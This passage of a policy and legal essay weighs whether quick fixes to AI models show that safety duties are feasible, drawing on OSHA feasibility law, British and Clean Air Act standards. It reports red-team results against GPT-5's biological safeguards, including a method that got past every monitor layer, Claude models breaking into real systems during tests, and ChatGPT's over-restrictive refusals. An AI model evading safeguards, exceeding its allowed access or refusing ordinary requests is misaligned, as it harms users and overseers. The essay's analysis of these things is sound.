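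A model can also represent a concept without giving anyone control over the related behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the difference between a loss on paper and a loss already settled. People tend to take more risk after the first and less after the second. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, they found a direction that separated the two situations, even on prompts they had not used to find it. They then pushed the model along this direction on 648 prompts that asked it to choose a wager and a level of risk. At all five strengths they tried, the median change in both choices was zero, and pushing the opposite way did not reverse the small average effects. The study covered one small model and one subtle concept, and another method might have worked. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a developer offers its ability to detect a concept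 inside its model as evidence of control.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.1-8B, the model that usually did not follow its system prompt. From its activations, they could predict with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts alone. On a smaller set of four conflicts, steering the model raised how often it followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, though two of the eight test conditions did not improve. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes resulted in only 15.6%.

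### From average cases to rare ones

A high average success rate can hide complete failure in one type of conversation. Suppose 0.15% of conversations showed suicidal intent, the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users affected. A model that mishandled all of these conversations but handled the rest acceptably would still have a 99.85% success rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. Even a 1% failure rate among them would affect 7,500 people a week.

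Flattery was easier to measure because it appeared throughout ordinary use. OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress were particularly hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be uncommon. A company can search for such conversations, as OpenAI did for its October 2025 update, but it must rely on a detector that may miss some of them. The company also needs a very large number of tests without a failure to show that a rare failure is as rare as it hopes.

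Anthropic ran into this difficulty in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts in which the models had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had full access to its own records and a strong reason to search them carefully, but its first count was still too low.

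A test can also miss whole groups of users. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in eight languages and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each model endorsed restricting people's rights. A system prompt telling the model to defend either individual rights or government authority shifted the answers considerably, but so did the language of the question. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A developer that corrected and tested a model's answers only in English would learn little about the answers Hindi speakers get.

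How much this gap matters depends on the duty. If a law requires a company to make a harm less common, an average is the right measure. A wrongful-death suit concerns one person's conversations, so evidence that the model usually behaves well addresses only part of the claim.

### From cooperative users to determined attackers

Hoscilowicz's experiment measures both a developer's control over a model and an attacker's, using a few sentences that either forbid misbehaviour or encourage it. The model refused on safety grounds in only 12.68% of its answers to the text that encouraged misbehaviour. A model's readiness to follow instructions is therefore evidence of the developer's control only if the developer can also stop other people's instructions from working.

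Some models are much better than others at obeying the system prompt when a user message attacks it. In the experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, user messages written in the style of an attack cut obedience to the system prompt to 2% or less in two Llama models, while Gemma-4-31B still obeyed it in most cases. Developers seem able to build this kind of resistance, but the study used fixed attack templates, and a determined person would adapt.

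Open-weight models are the hardest case because attackers can retrain them. Hoscilowicz reviews three possible remedies. Developers could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that an attacker who removed its refusals would gain little. They could release the model in encrypted form, though running it that way is still far too slow to be practical. Or they could train it so that later tampering damages its general abilities, which he regards as a deterrent at best. None of these remedies resembles a prompt edit or a rollback, so those quick fixes are not evidence that any of them would work.

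For models that stay on a company's servers, the best evidence comes from attacks by people the developer invites. OpenAI treated one GPT-5 model as potentially able to help with biological weapons and added several safeguards. In one exercise, attackers made 28,367 attempts and succeeded in 277, or 0.98%. That low rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0098)^100, or about 63%.

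But the attackers were testing the model's own resistance, and OpenAI also ran a separate monitor on its output. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful attacks and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not truly dangerous. The system also blocked the attackers about once every four messages, and OpenAI can ban an account that keeps trying. In another exercise, 19 specialists with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the model and reported 46 possible breaches. OpenAI judged three of these practically useful to someone developing a weapon, and said the monitor would have stopped them too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one method that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still fixing this when it published the card.

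These results show substantial control over a dangerous subject, but OpenAI achieved it with specialised monitors, account bans and months of planning. Someone arguing that resistance to attack is feasible should cite tests like these and does not need the Grok repairs.

### From short conversations to long ones

GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, did far worse on safety tests with extended conversations than on tests with single prompts. OpenAI had long tested its models with one harmful request at a time. For GPT-5, it also published results from tests with several rounds of conversation modelled on real use. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* takes GPT-4o's scores from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. When asked for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o gave answers that another AI model judged not unsafe under OpenAI's policies 100% of the time with single prompts and 73.5% of the time in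 conversations.

The Raines argue that the single-prompt tests gave an "illusion of perfect safety scores" for a product built for long conversations. Their criticism of the older tests is fair, but the drop of 26.5 points does not measure the effect of length alone. OpenAI deliberately made the newer tests harder because its recent models had almost perfect scores on the old ones. The card also generally compares GPT-5 with the latest versions of earlier models, so the 73.5% probably describes the GPT-4o of August 2025, not the version the teenager used in the spring. The two scores do show that a model can pass every single-prompt test and still fail in about a quarter of difficult conversations.

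The Raines also reject OpenAI's explanation that safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. They say ChatGPT often gave their son no warning even in a first exchange, and they blame OpenAI's decision to drop its rule of outright refusal. The disagreement affects how widely premise 2 applies. If the rule change was the main cause, OpenAI could have restored the old rule, a fix much like the quick ones. If the safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages, a new rule might also lose its effect.

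Academic research offers little help in deciding between these explanations, because Hoscilowicz collected only one answer per prompt and Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only single exchanges. OpenAI went further before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, adding tests in which software plays a difficult user through an extended conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI cautions that error rates on its hard test conversations do not represent average traffic. A regulator would need hard tests to find where a safeguard fails and data from real traffic to measure how often people encounter the failure.

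### From the targeted behaviour to side effects

In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, a notorious side effect of instructions that xAI meant to make the chatbot blunt and engaging. Side effects can also be too small for the public to notice. OpenAI's system cards give safety scores for successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model, and the card for GPT-5.3 Instant compares three versions on difficult conversations.

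| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime and similar conduct | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Violent crime and similar conduct | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |

The score for nonviolent crime rose by more than 26 points over two updates, but in the second update the other three scores fell by about three to six points. The same thing had happened after the October 2025 update for people in distress. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, the next version of the model fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance, while scores in other categories rose. These figures show that a gain can partly disappear with the next release, so a developer that meets a standard in October may no longer meet it a few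 months later. They do not prove that improving one behaviour harmed another, because scores vary a little from one run to the next and these versions differed in many ways.

Excessive caution is also a side effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. (The Raines deny that ChatGPT was ever restrictive.) On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the monitor that protects GPT-5 against biological misuse caught 83.8% of the dangerous conversations, but about 35% of the conversations it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous conversations. That is reasonable for weapons, but a filter with the same error rate for conversations about sadness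 would cut off many people who needed to talk.

Careless measurement can also make a damaged model look successfully steered. In one steering experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 98.3% of the outputs repeated the same words over and over. Some of these happened to pass the automatic check, so the model seemed to obey its system prompt in 27.6% of cases, about twice the normal rate.

### Which duties the inference supports

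Premise 2 can be useful without being true of every behaviour, because some safety duties concern behaviours very like those that developers have already steered. One such behaviour is refusing to undress a named woman in a photograph. The request is easy to recognise, usually from one message, and Grok's filter could already detect sexual images. The Raines can make a similar point about direct requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI's guidelines had once required a refusal, and the company's models had near-perfect scores when such requests came one at a time.

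For some of these duties, the developer can already detect the danger and needs only to act on it. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software can recognise self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and that it rated 23 of the teenager's 377 flagged messages as self-harm with more than 90% confidence. On those figures, even a cautious rule requiring intervention only above 90% confidence would have applied 23 times. The figures do not show whether intervening would have saved him or what the chatbot should have done. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

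The wording of a duty therefore affects how far premise 2 supports it. A developer could carry out the clinicians' proposal with a detector and a fixed message, which is close to what the companies have already done. A duty to respond "appropriately" throughout a long conversation is much harder to meet or even test, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed about which were good.

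The table below orders duties by how much support they get from the fact that developers have changed other behaviours quickly.

| What the duty requires | Closest evidence | Support from the quick fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a harmful change that the developer itself made | Rollbacks and prompt reversals within hours or days | Strong |
| Refuse a recognisable request from an ordinary user | Refusals for copyrighted text, existing image filters, high scores on single prompts | Strong, if the developer also measures wrongful refusals |
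| Make a widespread fault less common | A fall of 69% to 75% in flattery with GPT-5 | Good for a reduction, weak for a fixed maximum |
| Protect vulnerable people in long conversations | GPT-4o's 73.5% score; later improvements that took months | Limited |
| Withstand determined misuse of a model on the company's servers | Attack tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards | Very limited |
| Withstand misuse of an open-weight model | Experimental methods that attackers may be able to undo | Almost none |
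| Prevent rare and severe acts by AI agents | Break-ins that Anthropic found only by searching its records | Almost none |

Developers may still be able to do a lot to meet a duty that is low in the table. OpenAI's protection against biological misuse is probably stronger than anything xAI built for Grok's images, although the quick fixes give almost no evidence about it. For the duties in the lower rows, a court or regulator has to ask for tests of the particular danger, under the conditions in which it arises.

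## What "feasible" has meant in safety law

Premise 3 holds that the law should require what is feasible, so a developer's duties under it depend on what "feasible" means. Courts and officials have a long and detailed record of working this out in American workplace law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created an agency, OSHA, to set safety rules for employers. For toxic substances, the act requires OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Congress did not define the phrase, so companies and unions fought over it in court. They usually disputed the permissible exposure limit, the highest average concentration of a substance that workers may breathe over an eight-hour shift.

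### "Capable of being done"

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the Cotton Dust case. Raw cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. By the estimates before the Court, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, one in twelve, had its most disabling form, which resembles emphysema. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn manufacturing, 750 in weaving and 500 in most other work with cotton. It gave employers four years to comply and estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. The manufacturers argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

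The Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice William Brennan took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", as dictionaries defined it. He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA would therefore defy the statute if it struck a different balance. For example, if a comparison of costs and benefits supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility analysis supported 500, the manufacturers' reading would force OSHA to adopt the weaker limit. He added that when Congress wanted such a comparison, it said so, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allows federal projects whose benefits exceed their estimated costs.

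This reading is strict about cost, but it still leaves some workers unprotected. The industry had proposed a limit of 500 micrograms for yarn manufacturing, at which OSHA expected about 25% of workers to develop at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. The textile workers' union asked for 100, which OSHA rejected as beyond the "technological capabilities of the industry". OSHA adopted a limit of 200, even though it expected 13% of yarn workers to develop some degree of byssinosis at that level.

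The act also requires OSHA to show that a substance poses a significant risk before regulating it. Brennan suggested, too, that OSHA might not be able to require five respirators where one would protect a worker equally well, even if the industry could afford all five.

Before this decision, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations, had read "feasible" differently. Since 1976 it had held that judging economic feasibility meant weighing "all relevant cost and benefit factors". It had to reconsider that position in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982).

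### What the agency has to prove

A dictionary definition does not tell an agency how much evidence it needs. The D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981), a federal appeals court's review of OSHA's limit on lead, gives the fullest answer. It separates technological feasibility, which is whether a measure can be made to work, from economic feasibility, which is whether an industry can bear the cost and survive. (A statute that says only "technically feasible", as some AI laws do, may leave out the economic half.)

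To establish that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. Those controls may already be in use, or they may be ideas that engineers can refine and distribute before the deadline. OSHA does not have to identify a single correct device or prove that the industry will succeed. It can impose a limit that only the most advanced plants have reached, and only in some operations some of the time. It can also impose a limit that nobody has reached, if it has substantial evidence that companies "acting vigorously and in good faith" could develop the means.

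For a standard to be economically feasible, OSHA must produce a reasonable estimate of its cost and show that the expense will probably not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry. This test does not protect individual companies. The court quoted an earlier decision saying that the act would allow the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its competitors on safety. OSHA must also compare the total cost with the industry's profits and its ability to raise prices, so a large total does not by itself make a standard infeasible.

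Earlier rules had required employers to use engineering controls only where these were feasible, and it is hard to see how a rule that requires nothing infeasible could itself fail a feasibility test. The court resolved this by treating OSHA's initial evidence as creating a presumption that the industry can comply. A company can rebut the presumption later, either by asking for a temporary exemption, which may last up to three years with renewals, or by answering a citation with proof that the limit is unattainable in a particular operation or for all similar firms. The burden of proof is then on the company. Because this relief exists, the court required less of OSHA at the start.

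OSHA has seldom used all the freedom this gives it. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examined how the agency set limits for cadmium, 1,3-butadiene, hexavalent chromium and silica. OSHA looks for controls that are "commonly known, readily available" and already in some use, and asks whether they can meet the limit in most operations most of the time. It presumes that a limit is economically feasible if compliance costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue and less than 10% of its profits. Above those thresholds, it looks more closely but may still set the limit. The table lists three of the limits and the deaths OSHA estimated would remain under each.

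| Substance | Old limit | New limit | Stricter limit that OSHA considered or others urged | Extra cancer deaths expected per 1,000 workers over 45 years at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 100 (fumes) or 200 (dust) micrograms per cubic metre | 5 | No specific figure | 3 to 15 |
| 1,3-Butadiene | 1,000 parts per million | 1 | 0.2, from labour unions | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hexavalent chromium | 52 micrograms per cubic metre | 5 | 1, OSHA's own proposal | 10 to 45 |

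In every case, technology, not cost, determined how low OSHA set the limit. The note gives two reasons for OSHA's caution. OSHA learns what is possible mainly from site visits and industry surveys, which show what companies already do. It also does not count respirators, although it requires workers to wear them where ventilation and similar controls are not enough. If it counted them, it could call many lower limits feasible. What is "capable of being done" therefore depends partly on which measures the regulator counts.

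### The lead standard in numbers

OSHA inherited a limit of 200 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and proposed lowering it to 100 in 1975. The final rule, *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1978), set the limit at 50. For shifts longer than eight hours, the limit is 400 divided by the hours worked, so a ten-hour shift has a limit of 40 and the maximum total exposure per day stays the same.

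Feasibility also kept OSHA from setting a lower exposure limit for lead. The agency wanted workers' blood to contain no more than 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams. Its model predicted that 70.7% of workers would meet that goal at the new limit. OSHA accepted this result as a reasonable approximation, given what the industries could do and afford.

Every employer had to reduce exposure to 50 micrograms immediately, with respirators if necessary. Employers then had a period of years to reach the same level through engineering and changes in working practice alone. OSHA set the length of that period for each industry based on its resources, its record of innovation, the size and complexity of its plants, and how much it had to change.

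| Industry | Years to reach 100 micrograms | Years to reach 50 micrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Primary lead production (smelting ore) | 3 | 10 |
| Secondary lead production (recovering scrap) | 3 | 5 |
| Lead-acid batteries | 2 | 5 |
| Nonferrous foundries | 1 | 5 |
| Lead pigments | 3 | 5 |
| All other industries | No interim limit | 1 |

The court required little direct proof for primary smelting, where companies had ten years to comply. In sintering, which heats ore to drive off sulphur, consultants had found no operation with less than 1,000 micrograms of lead in the air, and one plant had 14,000. They doubted that the level could be reduced even to 100. OSHA relied instead on Melvin First of the Harvard School of Public Health, who testified that a properly enclosed machine releases no dust into the room. It also cited a new way of extracting lead that existed only in the laboratory. The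 D.C. Circuit upheld the limit and said the ten-year period was perhaps the most important reason.

For refining, a later stage, the evidence was one plant that had consistently kept the lead in its air between 50 and 100 micrograms. The plant had not quite met the new limit, but the court held that coming so close could by itself be substantial evidence that the limit was feasible for the industry. For drossing, which removes a crust of impurities from molten lead, OSHA conceded that workers would probably still need respirators. The court upheld the standard anyway, because failure in one operation does not make a limit infeasible for the whole process.

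OSHA estimated that the smelters would have to invest between $32 million and $47.2 million to reach 100 micrograms. It gave no figure for reaching 50, which depended on technology that did not yet exist. It also reduced the industry's estimates, partly because they included what some companies still had to spend to meet the old limit of 200. On this reasoning, a company that has neglected an existing duty cannot count catching up as a cost of the new one.

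The timetable slipped. The court sent OSHA's findings on several industries back for more work, and OSHA responded with *Occupational Exposure to Lead; Revised Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1981). Six industries challenged the new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled on them a decade later. In *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1995), OSHA decided that brass and bronze ingot makers "as a whole" could afford to reach 75 micrograms within six years, a weaker limit than the 50 it had set in 1978. According to an archived OSHA page, the agency could not require full compliance from all employers until May 2003, 24 years after the standard took effect. A feasibility standard can therefore set strict requirements and still give companies many opportunities to dispute each finding.

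### Claims of impossibility

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, is the best-known case of an industry declaring a limit impossible and then meeting it. The original ceiling was 500 parts per million. According to its rulemaking text, OSHA learned on 22 January 1974 that B.F. Goodrich had reported the deaths of several employees. Experiments in Bologna then showed that the gas caused angiosarcoma, a rare cancer, in rats at 250 parts per million. On 4 October OSHA adopted a limit of one part per million, averaged over eight hours.

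In March the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, an industry group, had called anything below 50 parts per million "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects failed warnings about regulation. In July a representative of Hooker Chemical testified that the company could not run its plants under a proposed rule allowing "no detectable level" of the gas, and predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. His claim was therefore not exactly about the limit that OSHA adopted.

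A federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975, in an opinion by the retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said that the opinion stressed the danger to the 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. The industry ended up complying by fairly ordinary means, which the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* lists as better control of leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned plants and new technology that meant workers no longer cleaned reactors by hand.

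The site also reports, citing the book *Deceit and Denial*, that compliance cost the industry a quarter of what was anticipated. The site argues against industry's warnings and gives the ratio without the sums behind it, so its report is better evidence that the predicted collapse did not happen than of what compliance cost. A collection of failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true. The brass and bronze makers, for instance, resisted the lead limit and eventually got a weaker one.

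*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a broader review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared what OSHA had predicted for a selection of its rules with what happened in the affected industries. It found OSHA's methods generally credible but identified two main shortcomings. OSHA paid too little attention to leading-edge technology and targeted innovation, which can sometimes control a hazard better and more cheaply than existing methods. It also gathered too little systematic information about the results of its rules. An agency that pays too little attention to new technology will tend to underestimate what companies can do, and gathering too little information about results keeps it from noticing the error.

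OSHA may have been too pessimistic about cotton dust. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that after textile mills reduced their dust to comply with the 1978 standard, crippling respiratory disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%. OSHA had expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least mild byssinosis. The 1% and 13% figures measure different degrees of illness in different groups, so they do not prove that OSHA was too pessimistic.

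These cases suggest that an AI regulator should give little weight to a developer's unsupported claim that a safeguard is impossible, though they give no reason to assume that every such claim is false. OSHA had engineering testimony about enclosures and ventilation, and an AI regulator would need comparable evidence about models.

### Two ways of weighing cost against risk

A regulator using feasibility analysis considers cost only to find out whether an industry can survive it. With cost-benefit analysis, the regulator puts a value on the harm a measure would prevent and requires the measure only if that value exceeds the cost.

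British law lies between these positions. Employers must generally do what is "reasonably practicable", a phrase that the Court of Appeal interpreted in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed, and the owner argued that it could not reasonably have propped up every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner escapes liability only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner had not proved that, and the miner's widow won. Parliament later used "reasonably practicable" in setting employers' general duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

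The invented figures below show where the three tests part company. Each row assumes that the measure works and that the risk is significant.

| Cost of the measure | Value of the harm prevented | Can the industry bear the cost? | Cost-benefit test | Reasonably practicable | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £2 million | Yes | Required | Required | Required |
| £1 million | £0.8 million | Yes | Not required | Required | Required |
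| £100 million | £0.8 million | Yes | Not required | Not required | Required |
| £10 million | £50 million | No | Required | Probably required | Not required |

Critics of feasibility analysis object to the results in both of the last two rows. In the third row, the law makes a rich industry spend £100 million to prevent very little harm. The cotton manufacturers made this objection when they warned that the limited resources available for workers' safety would be seriously misallocated. In the fourth row, the law tolerates a large and preventable harm because the industry causing it is poor. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* reports that the legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have warned of this second danger, underregulation, and argue that the feasibility standard has no normative basis. The lead standard illustrates their point. If two groups of workers face the same danger, it is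 hard to explain to the less protected group why their employer's finances should determine how well they are protected.

The most developed defence of the feasibility principle comes from Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*. He writes mainly about pollution law, where many statutes follow the principle. He argues that it matters who bears a burden as well as how large it is. Pollution concentrates death and illness on a few people, more or less at random, while the expense of preventing it usually spreads thinly over many customers and shareholders. In his view, sparing many people a small loss does not justify leaving someone else to die. The principle stops short of requiring measures so expensive that they would close plants across an industry, because the workers who lost their jobs would also suffer a concentrated harm.

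Driesen adds that elected legislators made this choice, and that an agency applying it avoids many of the difficulties of cost-benefit analysis, such as putting a price on illness and death. He also points out that many statutes take cost into account without weighing it against benefits, although advocates of cost-benefit analysis often present the alternative as ignoring cost.

His defence answers the complaint about the third row better than the complaint about the fourth. It explains why a law might require spending more than the calculated value of a life. It does less to justify the treatment of people injured by a marginal industry, who also suffer a concentrated harm. The defence also fits AI imperfectly, because when a chatbot becomes too cautious, much of the harm falls on users who lose a useful answer. They would be left out of an analysis that considered only whether the industry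 survives.

### What a quick change to a model would prove

Under the test in the OSHA lead case, a quick change is good evidence that a technique exists, and that evidence can be used against other companies too. Evidence that one refining plant had nearly met the limit supported a duty on all the smelters. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is similar evidence that any developer with a sound earlier version could restore it. But OSHA also had to connect the technique to a stated concentration of lead that a typical firm could reach in most of its operations. The repairs to Grok came with no such figures, so their results can't be compared with a limit. OpenAI did publish figures for its work on conversations with people in distress, but they come from one unusually large company.

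In the lead case, OSHA won with expert testimony and a laboratory process, without showing that any plant could sinter ore while meeting the new limit. A regulator with similar powers could require a safeguard that no developer had yet used, if it had credible evidence that developers could build one in time. The argument for raising developers' duties therefore depends less on quick fixes than its supporters may think.

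The time allowed for compliance would have to depend on the task. OSHA applied one lead limit to every industry but gave some industries a year to comply and primary smelters ten. An AI rule could likewise require a developer to withdraw a faulty instruction within a day but give the developer much longer to make a model safe in long conversations.

OSHA's more cautious practice is to look for controls that companies already know and use. The quick fixes would meet this version of "feasible" most easily, because system prompts, filters and rollbacks are all in common use. But a duty built only on them would require little beyond what the larger developers already do when the public complains.

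Being able to switch off a feature should be treated separately from being able to make it safe. A cotton mill could always have stopped the dust by closing, and Congress added the words about feasibility partly because Senator Peter Dominick feared a law that could "close every business in this nation". If withdrawing a product counted as a safeguard, every safety duty would be technologically feasible. xAI's restriction of Grok's image tool to paying subscribers therefore shows that the company could limit access quickly, but not that it could prevent abuse while offering the tool to the public.

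An edit to a system prompt costs so little that it would pass any plausible test of economic feasibility, including OSHA's thresholds of 1% of revenue and 10% of profits. Safeguards that need many specialists, like OpenAI's mental-health work, are harder cases. OpenAI's ability to pay for this work doesn't show that smaller developers could. Under the American test, some of them could go out of business without making the rule infeasible, but a rule that left only two or three companies able to compete might threaten the structure of the industry.

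A quick change would matter most under the British test, because the company has to prove that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A developer would find this very difficult to prove if it had already made the same change in an afternoon, at almost no expense. If the change had made the product much worse, the developer could count that loss as part of the sacrifice.

Under a cost-benefit test, the same change would show only the developer's costs. A regulator would still need to know how many injuries the change prevented and how many harmless requests it blocked.

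## Rules based on proven results and rules that demand more

OSHA defended its lead limit partly by citing a refinery that had nearly met it and partly by citing equipment that existed only in a laboratory. American law on air pollution and cars distinguishes these two grounds for a rule more sharply than workplace law does. A demonstrated-performance standard is based on results that someone has already achieved, while a technology-forcing standard sets a deadline for results that nobody has yet achieved.

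Proof that developers can steer their models supports a demonstrated-performance standard. If one company's chatbot refuses nearly every request for self-harm instructions, a regulator can ask other companies to match it. The same proof gives much weaker support to a rule that no chatbot may ever mishandle a suicidal user over months of conversation, because no developer has shown such a result. Anyone who cites the repairs to Grok in favour of that rule also needs to argue that developers could build such a chatbot in the time allowed.

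### The best-performer floor

The US Clean Air Act sets a very exact demonstrated-performance standard for hazardous pollutants such as mercury. Before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over how to limit these pollutants and set standards for only seven in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than 100 pollutants and told EPA to start from what polluters had already achieved.

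Under the U.S. Code, EPA sorts plants into categories, which it may divide by class, type or size, and collects data on each plant's emissions. In a category with 30 or more plants, the limit for existing plants can't be weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. In a smaller category, EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant has to do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. These minimum levels are called the floor, and EPA sets them without considering cost. It then decides whether to go beyond the floor, and must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable given cost, energy use and side effects on health and the environment.

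Suppose a regulator applies this method to AI. It gives twelve developers' models the same test conversations and counts how often each model supplies self-harm instructions. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Failure rate | Among the best five? | Meets a floor of 1.0%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.6% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.9% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1.1% | Yes | No |
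| E | 2.0% | Yes | No |
| F | 2.4% | No | No |
| G | 3.0% | No | No |
| H | 3.5% | No | No |
| I | 4.8% | No | No |
| J | 6.0% | No | No |
| K | 9.0% | No | No |
| L | 15.0% | No | No |

There are fewer than 30 developers, so the floor is the average of the best five results, (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 2.0) / 5 = 1.0%. Nine of the twelve developers would have to improve, including D and E, whose results helped to set the floor. A new model would have to match developer A's 0.4%. The average for all twelve is about 4.1%, and eight of them already do better than that.

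The floor depends heavily on how the regulator draws the categories. If it classed A to E as large companies and put the other seven in a separate category, the floor for those seven would be the average of F to J, or 3.9%, which is almost four times as lenient. Developers of open-weight models would have a good case for separate treatment, since they can't run a filter on someone else's computer, but their users might then get much weaker protection.

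Congress added several safeguards that an AI version would also need. In the larger categories, EPA leaves out of the average any plant that first reached the strictest existing emission rate within 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it adopts it, whichever is later. A new achievement therefore doesn't immediately bind everyone else. Waiting makes practical sense for AI too, because ChatGPT lost some of its October 2025 gains in the next release. Congress also barred EPA from basing its standards on measures that would compromise trade secrets. A standard of this kind requires rivals to match the leader's result, so they don't have to learn how the leader got it.

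Congress also required a second step, in case the best performers were not safe enough. Within eight years of setting a standard, EPA has to tighten it if that is necessary to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". For carcinogens, it has to act if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. An AI rule without this second step would allow whatever failure rate the five best developers had, however many people it hurt. EPA also has to review its standards at least every eight years, which is far too slow for a product that OpenAI updated five times in about a year.

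A floor of this kind has two weaknesses for AI. First, there are so few companies that the leaders could keep the standard low by agreeing not to compete on safety. The US Justice Department made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Second, regulators lack comparable data. EPA can compare plants because it can measure the same pollutant at each one. The published safety scores for AI models come mostly from tests that each developer designed for itself, so a regulator couldn't calculate a floor from them today.

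### "Adequately demonstrated"

Congress chose a looser formula for new plants in general. The U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources* requires EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost and energy needs into account. In the 1970s the D.C. Circuit allowed EPA to consider what plants would be able to do by the time a rule applied to them, as long as the agency did not rely on speculation. When EPA revises a limit, it must also consider any greater reductions that plants have "achieved in practice".

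The word "adequately" leaves room for argument, as shown by the dispute over carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust for underground storage. In 2024 EPA decided that capturing 90% of the gas was adequately demonstrated. On that basis it set emission limits, starting in 2032, for coal plants that would stay open in the long term and new gas plants that run most of the time. EPA relied heavily on Boundary Dam, a coal-fired unit in Canada with equipment designed to capture 90%. Opponents replied that the unit had usually captured less and that no full-sized power plant had sustained 90% capture over several years. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to repeal the limits, arguing among other things that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated.

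EPA thus reached opposite conclusions about much the same equipment in little more than a year. A law that required AI developers to use "adequately demonstrated" safeguards would invite the same dispute unless it specified how long a safeguard must have worked, in what share of cases, and whether one company's experience is enough. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 update produced gains at one company, which measured them itself on a version of ChatGPT that it soon replaced.

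### The automatic braking rule

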